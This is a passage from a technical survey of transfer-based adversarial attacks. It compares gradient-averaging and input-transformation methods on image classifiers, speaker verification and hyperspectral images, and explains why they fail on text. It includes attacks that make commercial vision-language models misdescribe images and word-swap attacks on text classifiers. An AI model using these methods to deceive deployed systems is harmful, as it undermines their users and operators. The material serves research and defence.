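PGN, the attack from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, penalises steep gradients. At each random neighbour it tries to increase $J(x)-\lambda\lVert\nabla J(x)\rVert_2$. The exact gradient of the penalty would require second derivatives, so PGN estimates it from two nearby gradients. If $u$ is the unit vector along the gradient, and the second point lies a short distance $h$ downhill, the direction to follow is approximately

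$$\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{h}\right)\nabla J(x)+\frac{\lambda}{h}\,\nabla J(x-hu).$$

For $h>\lambda$, this is a weighted average of two gradients, so the penalty amounts to more gradient averaging, with half of the points moved slightly downhill. PGN's success rate was about three percentage points higher than GRA's, but it processed 2.5 images per second compared with GRA's 4.7, because it computes two gradients per neighbour.

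MEF, short for maximin expected flatness, also looks for points where the loss is low, but without paying for a second gradient. Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, first presented the method under the name NCS. It tries to maximise

$$L = E(J)-\lambda\,\sigma(J),$$

the mean loss over 20 neighbours minus a multiple of its standard deviation. A high value of $L$ means that the loss is high and varies little, which is how they define a good flat region.

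The standard deviation has almost no direct effect in their settings. Differentiating $L$ gives neighbour $i$, whose loss is $J_i$, the weight

$$\frac1N\left(1-\lambda\,\frac{J_i-E(J)}{\sigma(J)}\right),$$

so neighbours with a lower loss count for more. But Qiu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to about 0.0006. With 20 neighbours, no loss can lie more than 4.4 standard deviations from the mean, so no weight changes by more than 0.3%. The attack therefore follows a nearly plain average.

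The search for the worst neighbours has to do the rest. Each neighbour starts at a random point up to 32 grey levels from the current image. Qiu and colleagues noticed that such points tend to have similar losses as the attack proceeds, which makes random sampling uninformative. They therefore want to move each point to the place within 2.4 grey levels of it where $L$ is lowest. If even these points have a high loss, the whole region does. An exact search would be expensive, so the attack reuses the gradient $\tilde g_{t-1,i}$ that it computed for the $i$-th neighbour in the previous step:

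$$x'_{t,i} = x_{t,i}-\gamma\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\tilde g_{t-1,i}),$$

with $\gamma = 2.4$. It then computes one gradient at the moved point, averages the 20 results, and passes the average to MI-FGSM. The reused gradient comes from a different random point, so it is only a rough guide to the downhill direction.

Qiu and colleagues report better transfer with a refined version, which replaces $\tilde g_{t-1,i}$ in this formula with $\tilde g_{t-2,i}-\tilde g_{t-1,i}$. As printed, the refined rule can move a neighbour in the opposite direction from the simple rule. Suppose a neighbour is at (120, 130) and its last two gradients were (0.2, −0.1) and then (0.5, −0.3). The simple rule moves it against the latest gradient, to (117.6, 132.4). The refined rule uses the difference, (−0.3, 0.2), and moves it along the latest gradient, to (122.4, 127.6). It always moves along the latest gradient in the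 attack's second step, when the older gradient is still zero. The refined version is therefore closer to a look-ahead than to a search for the worst neighbours, unless the sign is a misprint. A misprint seems unlikely, because the algorithm repeats the formula.

Niu and colleagues' gradient-guided sampling, which is designed to look ahead in this way, beat PGN by six points with half as many gradients. They also compared it with NCS, running each method ten times and averaging over six ordinary models, including the surrogate. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, guided sampling scored 85.1% and NCS 76.4%. With a vision transformer, the scores were 88.7% and 81.7%, and with Inception-v3 they were about level, at 69.6% and 70.4%.

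These results are hard to reconcile with MEF's lead in the benchmark. On the same six models, PGN averages 78.5% from ResNet-50, slightly more than NCS, whereas MEF beats PGN by seven points in the benchmark. Both studies report about 50% for PGN against a vision transformer, but the benchmark reports 68.4% for MEF, while the other study reports 53.6% for NCS. The benchmark may have run a later version of the method or used different settings. It did not include guided sampling.

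Guided sampling also combines well with input transformations. With DIM's random resizing, which requires no extra gradient computations, it averaged a 90.1% attack success rate over nine models, including the surrogate. With Admix, it averaged only 85.5%.

Niu and colleagues' perturbations, made by attacking three surrogates together, also misled multimodal language models, which take images as well as text. They reduced the average accuracy of five commercial models from 79.2% on unaltered images to 47.5%, while variance tuning reduced it only to 70.0%.

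### Rearranging and tilting the image

Block shuffling and rotation (BSR) cuts the image into blocks, shuffles them and rotates each one slightly. SIA and the block stretching method in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) keep the blocks in order.

*Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Liang, Cao and Xiao, 2026) changes the perspective of the whole image. The attack moves each corner at random by up to 30% of the height and width, then warps the image to fit. The warp has eight degrees of freedom, two for each corner. Straight lines stay straight, but parallel lines may converge, as they do when a camera views a wall at an angle.

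If all four corners move independently, they almost never form a parallelogram, so simpler changes such as shifts rarely occur. The attack therefore moves all four corners freely in only 40% of the copies. In 30% it moves three corners and places the fourth to complete a parallelogram, and in 20% it moves two opposite corners and completes a rectangle. The remaining 10% are shifts. Each step averages the gradients of 20 copies.

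In an ablation with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the success rate depended on the kind of copy. Averaged over eight models including the surrogate, it was 73.6% with shifts alone, 75.2% with rectangles, 76.9% with parallelograms, 80.7% with free corners and 82.9% with the mixture of all four.

More distortion can lower the rate, though. It fell to 78.1% when the corners could move by 45% instead of 30%. Elastic warping, which also bends straight lines, reached only 23.0% against one vision transformer, compared with 49.3% for free corners. Liang and colleagues suggest that the warping disrupts the structure that keeps the gradient stable. As in the Admix and variance tuning papers, they chose their settings on the same victim models for which they report results.

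*Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024) describes L2T, short for "learn to transform", which chooses transformations during the attack. Each transformation is a sequence of operations, and each operation has its own probability. A sequence of two operations with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.02. At every step the attack draws several sequences, updates the image with the gradients of the transformed copies, and then adjusts the probabilities to favour more useful operations.

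OPS combines random noise around the image, as in variance tuning, with image transformations, as in DIM and its successors. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) gives pseudocode for a variant. The variant draws $N_e$ noise samples, applies $N_p$ transformations to each noisy image, and averages all the gradients with that of the current image, which makes $N_eN_p+1$ gradients per step. OPS requires a lot of computation because of the number of combinations.

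### How much of the gain is left at equal cost?

Liang and colleagues measured the computing time of several of these attacks. The success rates (%) below are averages over only the four transformer-based victim models, because nearly all the attacks fool the convolutional networks on more than 95% of images. SID resizes the image to several scales and blends parts of the resized copies.

| Attack | Copies per step | Seconds per image | Four transformers |
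|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 20 | 0.82 | 53.1 |
| BSR | 20 | 0.73 | 55.4 |
| SID | 20 | 1.22 | 65.1 |
| Perspective changes | 20 | 0.74 | 66.4 |
| Perspective changes and SID | 20 | 0.96 | 71.5 |
| L2T | up to 225 | 8.13 | 82.1 |
| OPS | 200 | 6.31 | 86.7 |

The first five attacks use the same number of copies, so the 18 points between SIA and the combination in the fifth row come from better copies. The combination makes each copy with one of two methods, chosen at random. Adding DIM's resizing and TIM's blur, neither of which requires more gradients, raises the combination's rate to 76.2%. This closes about two thirds of the gap between BSR and OPS with a tenth of OPS's copies. Liang and colleagues did not run OPS with 20 copies, so their results do not show how much of the remaining 10 points comes from OPS's extra gradients.

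Using fewer copies may reduce transfer only slightly if the copies are varied enough. Yun, Weingarten and colleagues (2024), in *The Ultimate Combo*, collected 46 simple augmentations used to train networks, including greyscale conversion, blurring and artificial fog. They added Admix and the combination of SIM, DIM and TIM, then searched for the best selection. The resulting attack uses 33 of the 48 and makes 165 copies per step. Using a random 30 of those copies gave about the same transfer and cut the time per image from 40.3 to 5.5 seconds. Increasing the number of copies in the older attacks made them slower but hardly improved transfer.

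The full attack succeeded on 92.6% of images against ordinary networks and 91.8% against adversarially trained ones. The combination of SIM, DIM and TIM with variance tuning, using 105 copies, succeeded on 82.9% and 82.5%, respectively. The adversarially trained networks were of the early kind used in 2021.

Most of the 46 augmentations work best on separate copies. When Yun and colleagues applied a smaller selection one after another to the same picture, transfer fell from 88.9% to 26.1%. The surrogate correctly classified only 21.0% of the resulting pictures, compared with 82.4% when each augmentation had its own copy. This supports the suggestion, made in the 2023 search for combinations, that too many changes at once can make a copy too unlike anything the surrogate has learned.

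The list of 33 is weak evidence of which augmentations matter. Yun and colleagues used a genetic search, which recombines the more successful selections over several rounds. They ran only two rounds with 20 selections each, and the starting selections included each augmentation with a probability of 55%, so chance strongly influenced the final list. The search also scored selections on the same ImageNet victim models used in the reported results, which probably inflates the success rates somewhat.

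With Inception-v3 as the source model, SIM combined with DIM and TIM had an average success rate of 81.8% using five copies per step. Adding greyscale copies raised this to 87.0% with ten copies, while adding variance tuning instead raised it to 88.8% with 105. Greyscale copies thus gave about three quarters of variance tuning's gain with about a tenth as many gradients.

### Targeted attacks

Attacks transfer far less often when they must produce one particular wrong answer. Using perturbations made on ResNet-50, Niu and colleagues' guided sampling produced the chosen answer for an average of 8.5% of images across eight other models, compared with 1.5% for PGN and 0.5% for variance tuning. The published averages are higher, at 17.7%, 6.8% and 11.2% respectively, because they include results on ResNet-50 itself.

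Clean Feature Mixup (CFM), a method designed for targeted attacks, moves the mixing inside the network. After certain convolutional layers and every fully connected layer, it randomly mixes the features of the image under attack with those of unaltered images. The perturbation then has to produce the target class despite this interference. The unaltered images stay the same throughout the attack, so an attacker can compute their features once and reuse them, and the mixing need not add gradient computations.

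The success rates (%) below come from Wang and colleagues' benchmark, which gave targeted attacks 300 steps instead of ten and again used ResNet-50 as the surrogate. "Everywhere" is an attack that works on many small regions of the image so that the target class appears in whichever part of the image the victim model relies on. HGD, the denoiser that behaved rather like an undefended network in the untargeted tests, has its own column.

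| Attack | Average of 13 models | Seven undefended victims | HGD | Other four defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSR | 23.6 | 27.0 | 17.7 | 0.1 |
| CFM | 37.7 | 47.6 | 54.2 | 0.4 |
| Everywhere | 41.3 | 54.0 | 56.3 | 0.6 |
| L2T | 56.6 | 77.6 | 86.8 | 1.5 |
| OPS | 37.7 | 23.7 | 70.0 | 42.4 |

L2T beats Everywhere by 15 points on targeted attacks, although L2T was not designed for them and Wang and colleagues describe Everywhere as the best input transformation for the purpose. Every attack in the table except OPS fails almost completely against the four defences other than HGD.

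CFM and OPS have the same overall average, but CFM does twice as well as OPS against undefended models, while OPS does better against the defences. The OPS results look odd because it produces the target class on 45.2% of images against the adversarially trained model but on only 19.7% against the undefended VGG-16. In the untargeted test, OPS did worse against the adversarially trained model (60.9%) than against VGG-16 (98.8%).

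A possible explanation is that the OPS results for the defences count every misclassification, not just those into the target class. The benchmark's written definition of success counts any wrong answer. But the near-zero results for the other attacks show that Wang and colleagues used the stricter count for those. If any wrong answer counted, ordinary errors alone would give an adversarially trained model a score of nearly 40%. The 45.2% for OPS is only slightly above that, so its apparent success against defences needs checking before anyone relies on it.

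## What must the input be like for these methods to work?

Almost all the experiments so far use photographs, and the attacks' formulas rely on several properties of photographs. Admix's $x+0.2x'$, for instance, works only if the sum of two inputs is also an input the network can use. Text lacks most of these properties. Sound and other kinds of images do have them, but attacks on those inputs have had mixed success.

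### What the algorithms assume

Every attack here changes the input in steps that use the sign of the gradient. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, so the input's values must be able to change by small amounts, and each step must end on a valid input. Pixels meet both conditions, since a step of 1.6 grey levels gives another image, and rounding the pixel values for storage hardly changes that image.

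Variance tuning also requires that small changes to the input in any direction preserve its content. If noise shifts each pixel up or down by at most 24 levels, a pixel in the middle of the range can take 49 whole values, and any combination of these values across the image still shows the same scene with some grain.

Admix works only if the sum of two inputs is still a usable input and the first input's label still applies after a faint copy of the second is added. The two inputs must also share a grid, so that every value in one has a counterpart in the other. Photographs of the same size meet this requirement. The objects in them don't have to line up, so a walking stick can overlap a washer anywhere.

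SIM, DIM and TIM rely on changes to an image that preserve its label, such as changes in brightness, size or position. The attack must also be able to use the gradient at the altered copy to compute the gradient for the original, which the chain rule allows for shifted or darkened images.

The copies themselves can bend the rules, as Admix's over-bright pixels do. Only the finished adversarial example has to be valid.

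| Requirement | Where it enters | Photographs | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values can change by small amounts | Gradient, budget | Yes | No, characters and tokens change as a whole |
| A signed step ends on a valid input | Every step | Yes, after clipping and rounding | Almost never |
| The sum of two inputs is usable | Admix | Yes | Only as vectors inside the network |
| Two inputs share a fixed grid | Admix | Yes, after resizing | No, lengths differ |
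| The label survives a faint mixture | Admix | Usually | One token can reverse it |
| Many harmless variations | SIM, DIM, TIM, variance tuning | Brightness, shift, size, noise | Rewordings, with no route back for the gradient |

### Adding a fifth of one sentence to another

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, and the model uses that number to look up the token's embedding, the vector that represents it internally.

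Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative. An attacker applies Admix to the negative review "the film was dull", using "a warm and funny story" as the add-in. The token numbers below are invented.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review under attack | the (12) | film (845) | was (31) | dull (6210) | none |
| Add-in | a (7) | warm (1930) | and (15) | funny (2405) | story (660) |
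| First number + 0.2 × second | 13.4 | 1231 | 34 | 6691 | 132 |

No token has the number 13.4. The other sums belong to tokens, but the numbering is arbitrary, so token 1231 might be "harbour" and token 132 might be a comma. Even the smallest change, from 845 to 846, replaces "film" with an unrelated word. The loss has no gradient with respect to these numbers, because the model uses them only to look up rows in a table.

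A one-hot vector avoids the arbitrary numbering. It has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token it represents and 0 everywhere else. Adding 20% of "warm" to "film" gives a vector with 1 in one place and 0.2 in another. Dividing by 1.2 turns these into weights of 5/6 for "film" and 1/6 for "warm". This mixture doesn't correspond to any token, so it can't appear in a text. Choosing the token with the largest weight gives "film" again, so the add-in leaves the review unchanged.

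Embeddings do allow mixtures. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, convert a vector of weights $\pi$ over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens into an embedding by averaging:

$$e(\pi)=\sum_{j=1}^{V}\pi_j\,e(j).$$

If "film" had the embedding (1, 2) and "warm" had (3, −1), the mixture would be (1.33, 1.5). Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but the calculation is the same. The network can process this vector and return a gradient. Since Admix discards its copies anyway, an attacker could run its averaging on embeddings after cutting the add-in to four tokens. But the attack still has to end with a sentence, and (1.33, 1.5) is much closer to "film" than to "warm".

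The attacker could instead mix whole tokens, replacing one of the four with its counterpart from the other sentence. This gives "a film was dull", "the warm was dull", "the film and dull" or "the film was funny". The second and third are ungrammatical, and the fourth has the opposite meaning, so "negative" is no longer its correct label. The first is still grammatical and negative, but it takes almost nothing from the other sentence.

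Guo and colleagues make a similar point about edit budgets. Inserting "not" is a single-token edit, but it can negate a whole sentence, so limiting the number of edits does not preserve meaning the way a limit of 16 grey levels preserves a picture.

"The film was dull" can be paraphrased as "a boring film", which means much the same but has three tokens instead of four, in a different order. The gradient at "boring" describes small changes to the embedding of "boring", and the chain rule can't convert it into a gradient for the original review. An attacker who shifts a photograph knows where each pixel went, and so can map the gradient back to the original image.

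### Why small steps and noise do not reach another token

Some early attacks on text replaced the signed step with a move in embedding space. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models* (Ren, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes how these attacks moved a word's vector along the gradient and then chose the word with the nearest vector. If the move is small, the nearest word is the original word.

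Random noise has the same problem, and having many dimensions makes it worse. Suppose two embeddings differ by $\delta$ in each of $n$ entries, so that they lie $D=\delta\sqrt n$ apart. Now add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to every entry of one of them. The noisy vector is closer to the other token only if the noise carries it more than $D/2$ along the line between the two. The component of the noise along that line has a standard deviation of just $s$, however large $n$ is. The required distance, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

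$$\frac{D/2}{s}=\frac{\delta\sqrt n}{2s}.$$

With 768 entries, a common size, and noise as large in each entry as the difference between the tokens ($s=\delta$), this is 13.9 standard deviations. Even with 50,000 other tokens at the same distance, the chance that any of them becomes the nearest is below $10^{-38}$.

Reaching one particular token 2.3% of the time would require noise whose total length is nearly seven times the distance between the tokens. In a large vocabulary, noise of that size often leads to some other token, but which one is random. Real embeddings are less evenly spaced, and near-synonyms may lie closer together, so some swaps need less noise than calculated here.

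Every noisy version of a photograph is itself a valid image, so it doesn't matter that adding noise fails to produce another particular photograph.

An attacker could skip the small steps and use the gradient to choose among whole tokens. The gradient estimates the effect of replacing embedding $e$ with $e'$ as

$$J(e')-J(e)\approx (e'-e)\cdot\nabla J(e).$$

Using the gradient to predict the effect of a token swap means extending the slope at one point over the full distance between two tokens. Suppose, as an invented example, that the loss on the straight line from "dull" ($t=0$) to "slow" ($t=1$) is $J(t)=0.5+2t-2.3t^2$. The slope at "dull" is 2, so the predicted loss rises from 0.5 to 2.5 after the swap. The actual loss falls to 0.2, and the classifier's confidence in the right answer rises from 61% to 82%. The same gradient works well over a twentieth of the distance, where the predicted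 rise is 0.1 and the true rise is 0.094.

The loss on this line peaks at about 0.93, a little before the halfway point. The classifier gives the right answer a probability of only 39% there, so an attack on embeddings would succeed, but no sentence produces the embedding at that point.

Averaging over noise does not correct the prediction in this example, because the slope changes at a steady rate and symmetric noise around "dull" leaves the average slope at 2. Averaging the slope along the whole line to the candidate token would give exactly −0.3, the true change. But the attacker would have to compute a separate average for each candidate, and could get the same number by running the model once on the changed sentence.

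### Three separate obstacles

Admix fails on text because it adds a faint copy of one input to another, and no valid sentence corresponds to such a sum of two sentences. Variance tuning and the signed step fail because a text has no other valid texts within a small distance of it. Neither obstacle depends on the victim model, so both would remain even if the attacker had full access to it.

Differences between tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, make transfer harder. A surrogate may treat "dull" as one token while the victim splits it into "du" and "ll". The victim also has its own table of embeddings, so a perturbation of the surrogate's embeddings can't be carried over directly. The attacker has to send text, which the victim splits with its own tokeniser. Replacing "dull" with "drab" might swap one token for another in the surrogate but replace two tokens with one in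 the victim, which moves every later token one position earlier.

Image classifiers also prepare their input differently, but this does less damage: resizing and cropping weakened I-FGSM only slightly in the TA-Bench experiments.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, say that gradient-based transfer attacks on images do not carry over to text partly because text is discrete and partly because tokenisation differs. They do not measure how much each contributes. A shared tokeniser would remove only the tokenisation obstacle, and attacks that replace whole words can avoid some of it, but text would still be discrete in both cases.

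A mismatch between tokenisers hurts an attack that computes one gradient per step as much as one that computes 21, so it is not a special problem for gradient averaging. For text, gradient averaging lacks suitable copies of the input, either mixed or slightly changed.

Averaging gradients also takes a lot of computation on large models. Each gradient requires a forward pass and a backward pass, which together take at least about twice the computation of a forward pass alone. The computation for variance tuning's 210 gradients per input could therefore run about 420 forward passes instead, each measuring the true effect of one candidate edit. Gradients are still the better use of computation on photographs, because a single gradient estimates the effect of changing every pixel value at once and is accurate for small changes. On text, a gradient estimates the effect of every token in the vocabulary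 at once, but these estimates are often inaccurate.

### Hyperspectral and satellite images

If the methods need continuous values on a shared grid, they should also work on inputs other than ordinary photographs. Hyperspectral images are similar to photographs, but they record dozens or hundreds of narrow bands of the spectrum at every point instead of three colours. Researchers use them to identify crops or land cover from the air.

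Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) attacked hyperspectral image classifiers in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification Using 3D Structure-invariant Transformation*. Their method cuts the image into blocks across both the picture and the spectrum, and alters each block at random. It averages the gradients of ten copies and also tries to disrupt the surrogate's intermediate signals. They compared it with SIA and BSR, which come from work on ordinary photographs.

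The table shows how accurately four victim models classified a data set with 48 spectral bands and 20 classes, at the larger of two perturbation budgets. ResNet-18 is the surrogate, every attack uses momentum, and lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Attack | VGG-11 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7 | 98.7 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 57.2 | 54.0 | 60.0 | 48.4 |
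| BSR | 45.7 | 46.1 | 45.7 | 36.4 |
| SIA | 37.5 | 35.2 | 42.5 | 32.5 |
| Blocks across the spectrum | 33.6 | 31.9 | 41.4 | 30.6 |

SIA lowers the average accuracy by 18 points compared with MI-FGSM, and the specialised method lowers it by a further 2.6, so most of the gain came from a method not designed for spectra. SIA also outperformed BSR here, but BSR did slightly better on ImageNet, so the best transformation may depend on the kind of image. Liu, Zhu and colleagues cite Admix and variance tuning but did not test them.

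*Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025) tested Admix on remote-sensing images and compared it with a new attack that mixes images only in certain regions and uses a different loss. The new attack reached an average success rate of 90.4%, which the paper describes as a 38.4% improvement over Admix in similar computing time. Admix's rate was therefore about 52% if the improvement is in percentage points, or about 65% if it is relative. At either rate, mixing in other images works outside everyday photographs, though mixing only parts of the picture may work better.

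### Sound

In principle, sound meets the requirements at least as well as photographs do. A recording is a list of numbers, each of which can be changed slightly. Two recordings can be added together, just as two sounds combine in a room. A little noise, a change of volume or a short delay seldom changes what a listener hears.

In *Interpretable Spectrum Transformation Attacks to Speaker Recognition*, Yao, Luo and Zhang (2023) attacked speaker verification systems, which decide whether a recording comes from a particular enrolled person. At each step, their attack makes 20 copies of the recording, adds Gaussian noise to each, randomly strengthens or weakens its frequency components, and averages the copies' gradients. It otherwise follows I-FGSM, without momentum.

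They report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. It is between 1% and 2.2% without an attack. With ResNetSE34L as the surrogate, the rates (%) under attack were as follows.

| Attack | Gradients per step | ECAPA-TDNN | ResNetSE34V2 | RawNet3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 1 | 16.0 | 18.6 | 9.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 22.6 | 25.6 | 16.2 |
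| Average over 20 altered copies | 20 | 44.0 | 43.4 | 37.0 |

Averaging more than doubled the error rates that I-FGSM caused on all three victim models. It also beat the momentum method, MI-FGSM, with quieter perturbations, so that advantage did not come from loudness. The number of copies and the width of the noise had much the same effects as on images. Transfer was worst with a single copy, and gains slowed beyond 20 copies. As the noise widened, transfer rose and then fell slightly, peaking at a standard deviation of 44, just above the perturbation budget of 40.

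Attacks were harder when the model had to identify one speaker among ten. With ECAPA-TDNN as the surrogate, the averaged attack made ResNetSE34L classify 27.7% of recordings as the attacker's chosen speaker, compared with 7.7% for MI-FGSM.

The results with RawNet3 as the surrogate show that continuous input is not enough. RawNet3 takes the raw sound wave as input, while the other three systems first convert the wave into a spectrogram, which shows the strength of each frequency over time. Perturbations made on RawNet3 hardly affected the other systems. Yao and colleagues conclude that spectrograms are better than raw waves for making adversarial examples. But the attacks were already weak on RawNet3 itself, before any transfer, and averaging made them weaker. I-FGSM raised RawNet3's error rate to 19.4%, and the averaged attack raised it only to 2.6%.

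Transfer has been much less successful when the victim model must produce a transcript. *The Faults in our ASRs* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech and speaker recognition, found that most papers on gradient-based audio attacks did not test transfer, and that those that did mostly failed to achieve it. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) cites experiments in which targeted attacks on the speech recogniser DeepSpeech2 did not transfer even between models that differed only in their training random seed. It also mentions recurrent networks and vocabulary size as possible causes.

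Another survey, *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021), adds that good surrogates are hard to train because speech recognisers usually learn from much more data than image classifiers. It discusses borrowing methods from image attacks, including the 2018 attack that averages gradients over Gaussian noise.

Speech denoisers, which remove background noise from recordings, are also hard to attack by transfer. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) tested perturbations that people cannot hear. These did not transfer between architectures, or even between three versions of the same architecture. Attacking two versions together made the third version's output somewhat worse, but it was still intelligible. In earlier work cited by the paper, audible perturbations did transfer, so the requirement that perturbations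 be inaudible may partly explain the failure.

The experiments behind these failures did not compare attacks with and without averaging, so they do not show that averaging is useless for speech. The attacker's goal may matter more than the type of input. An attacker can fool a verification system by pushing one score across a threshold, but forcing a particular transcript requires the right output at many moments in a row, much as a targeted attack on an image classifier requires one particular class. *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (2026) still calls poor transfer "particularly severe in audio".

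### Images given to language models

Vision-language models accept images as well as text and answer in text. They are a useful test because the victim is a language model but the perturbation is in the pixels. If language models themselves were the obstacle, averaging should not help these perturbations transfer.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, tried to make commercial models describe one picture as if it were another. They started from an attack that computes each gradient on a single random crop of the picture. On vision transformers, even two crops that shared most of their pixels gave dissimilar gradients in the shared area. With the goal held fixed, the cosine similarity fell below 0.1 once the overlap was less than 80%. In the full attack, where the goal also varied, the similarity between consecutive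 steps was close to zero. The gradients of a ResNet-50 were much more consistent.

The proposed explanation is that a vision transformer's patches lie on a fixed grid, so moving the crop by a few pixels changes the content of every patch and therefore the whole pattern of the gradient. Like text, the image enters the network in pieces, but the pixel values within each piece are still continuous.

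Averaging the gradients of ten crops per step, together with a steadier choice of goal, raised the similarity between steps to about 0.2. If single gradients have a similarity of $c$, two independent averages of $K$ gradients have a similarity of about

$$\frac{Kc}{1+(K-1)c}.$$

For ten crops, a value of 0.2 corresponds to $c=0.024$, so averaging can bring out a common direction even when the crops share it only very faintly.

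Averaging the gradient over independent crops reduces its variance, as averaging over noisy copies of a photograph does. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) proves that averaging over several views of the target image, the picture the attacker wants the victim model to see, also reduces this variance.

The complete attack, which includes several other changes, raised the success rate from 40% to 60% on GPT-6 Astra, from 40% to 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and from 85% to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Removing only the averaging over crops lowered the success rate from 68% to 57% on GPT-6 Astra and from 58% to 44% on GPT-6 Luna.

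Those drops are less certain than they look, because each rate comes from 100 pairs of images. The complete attack also scored 76% on GPT-6 Luna elsewhere in the paper, so its results on that model differ by more than the 14 points that averaging seems to add. The results on the two larger GPT-6 models are steadier. Going from 5 to 40 crops raised the success rate from 62% to 70% on GPT-6 Astra and from 60% to 70% on GPT-6.1 Sol.

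The extra crops multiply the number of forward and backward passes through the surrogates. The new attack did better with 100 steps than the old one did with 500, but it used ten crops per step, so it still computed gradients on twice as many crops.

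## What has been tried on text instead?

Most attacks on text classifiers replace whole words and compare the classifier's outputs on complete sentences, so they don't need small steps. The classifiers in these experiments label the sentiment of a review, the topic of a news item, or whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference).

### Swapping whole words

A typical attack first scores how important each word is, often by deleting it and measuring how far the classifier's confidence falls. It then replaces words in order of importance, choosing the substitute that lowers the confidence most each time. The attack stops when the classifier gives a wrong answer or the number of changed words reaches a limit. TextFooler takes its substitutes from words with similar embeddings, and BAE uses a language model to suggest words that fit the context. *destroR* (2025) describes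 both as standard baselines.

Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that "the film was dull" is negative. Deleting "film" lowers this to 88% and deleting "dull" lowers it to 40%, so the attack replaces "dull" first. If replacing it with "slow" lowers the confidence to 70% and "drab" lowers it to 45%, the attack uses "drab", and the classifier now labels the review positive.

This search fixes each word before moving to the next, so it can miss substitutions that only work together. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered sentences, recombines the more successful ones and adds random changes. In a particle swarm, each sentence copies some words from its own best version so far and some from the best sentence in the group.

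These searches have to query the victim model many times. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020), Yuan, Zheng and colleagues attacked 63 classifiers on AG News, a set of news items on four topics. PWWS, which picks words one at a time, succeeded on 69.1% of texts with an average of 176 queries, and a genetic attack succeeded on 82.4% with an average of 381.

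Gradients can replace most of the queries, but they only roughly predict the effect of swapping one word for another. HotFlip, an early attack of this kind, uses the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible swap. In *TextGrad*, Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) ran HotFlip against BERT, a language model from 2018, on short film-review sentences. HotFlip succeeded on 56.1% of them and TextFooler on 82.8%. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018) likewise found that scoring words by the classifier's outputs worked better than scoring them by gradients.

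The estimate may be more reliable when the attack considers only close synonyms. Xiaosen Wang and Kun He, who later presented variance tuning, tried this in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method against Synonym Substitution* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2020). Their attack, FGPM, uses one gradient to estimate the effect of every synonym swap, makes the most promising swap, and repeats. FGPM took 29 seconds to attack an LSTM (a recurrent network) on 200 news items, while PWWS took almost eight hours.

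FGPM's adversarial texts transferred between models about as well as those of slower attacks. Wang and colleagues generated them on a convolutional network, where they lowered accuracy from 87.5% to 37.5%. The same texts lowered an LSTM's accuracy from 90.5% to 72.5%. The slower PWWS lowered it to 70.5%, which amounts to four more misclassified texts. FGPM uses no momentum, mixing or averaging, although its inventors soon used all three on images.

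### What makes a changed sentence transfer?

The 2020 study of 63 classifiers also measured which differences between models reduced transfer most. Yuan and colleagues used transfer between two classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights as the baseline, then changed one property at a time. With PWWS on AG News, transfer fell 28.6 points below the baseline when surrogate and victim split the text differently. It fell 19.7 points when they had different architectures, 8.5 when they started from different word embeddings, and 6.6 when they differed in depth.

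This supports the view that tokenisation is itself an obstacle, but the test compared models that read whole words, pieces of words or single characters. Two current language models that both read pieces of words differ much less. The genetic attack gave the same order, but the effects were only 1.3 to 3.0 points.

Yuan and colleagues also derived fixed replacement rules, called HAWR. For every word in the training texts and every permitted synonym, they measured how the swap changed the combined output of six surrogates, then averaged the change over all the texts containing the word. As in gradient averaging, a swap scores well only if it works in many contexts. But HAWR measures the actual effect of each whole swap, without using gradients or small steps.

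The rules need no access to the victim model. They succeeded on an average of 69.0% of AG News texts across the 63 classifiers, almost the same as PWWS, which used 176 queries. That average includes the six surrogates, which Yuan and colleagues had chosen because their examples transferred well within this pool. A fairer test used three unseen models for natural language inference, where new rules succeeded on 68% to 74% of texts and TextFooler on 68% to 76%. All these attacks could change up to 30% of the words.

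A simpler set of rules used only counts of how often each word occurs with each label in the training data, and no neural network. It still succeeded on 39.6% of AG News texts and 79.0% of film reviews. One rule for negative reviews replaces "excellent" with "splendid", which is more closely associated with positive reviews in the training data. Much of the transfer between text classifiers therefore seems to come from word associations that they all learn from the same data.

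### GBDA optimises a distribution over tokens

Guo and colleagues found a way to use small steps on text in 2021. Their attack, GBDA, searches for a probability distribution over sentences instead of a single sentence. For a text of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, it adjusts an $n\times V$ matrix $\Theta$. Row $i$ gives the probabilities for position $i$:

$$\pi_i=\mathrm{softmax}(\Theta_i).$$

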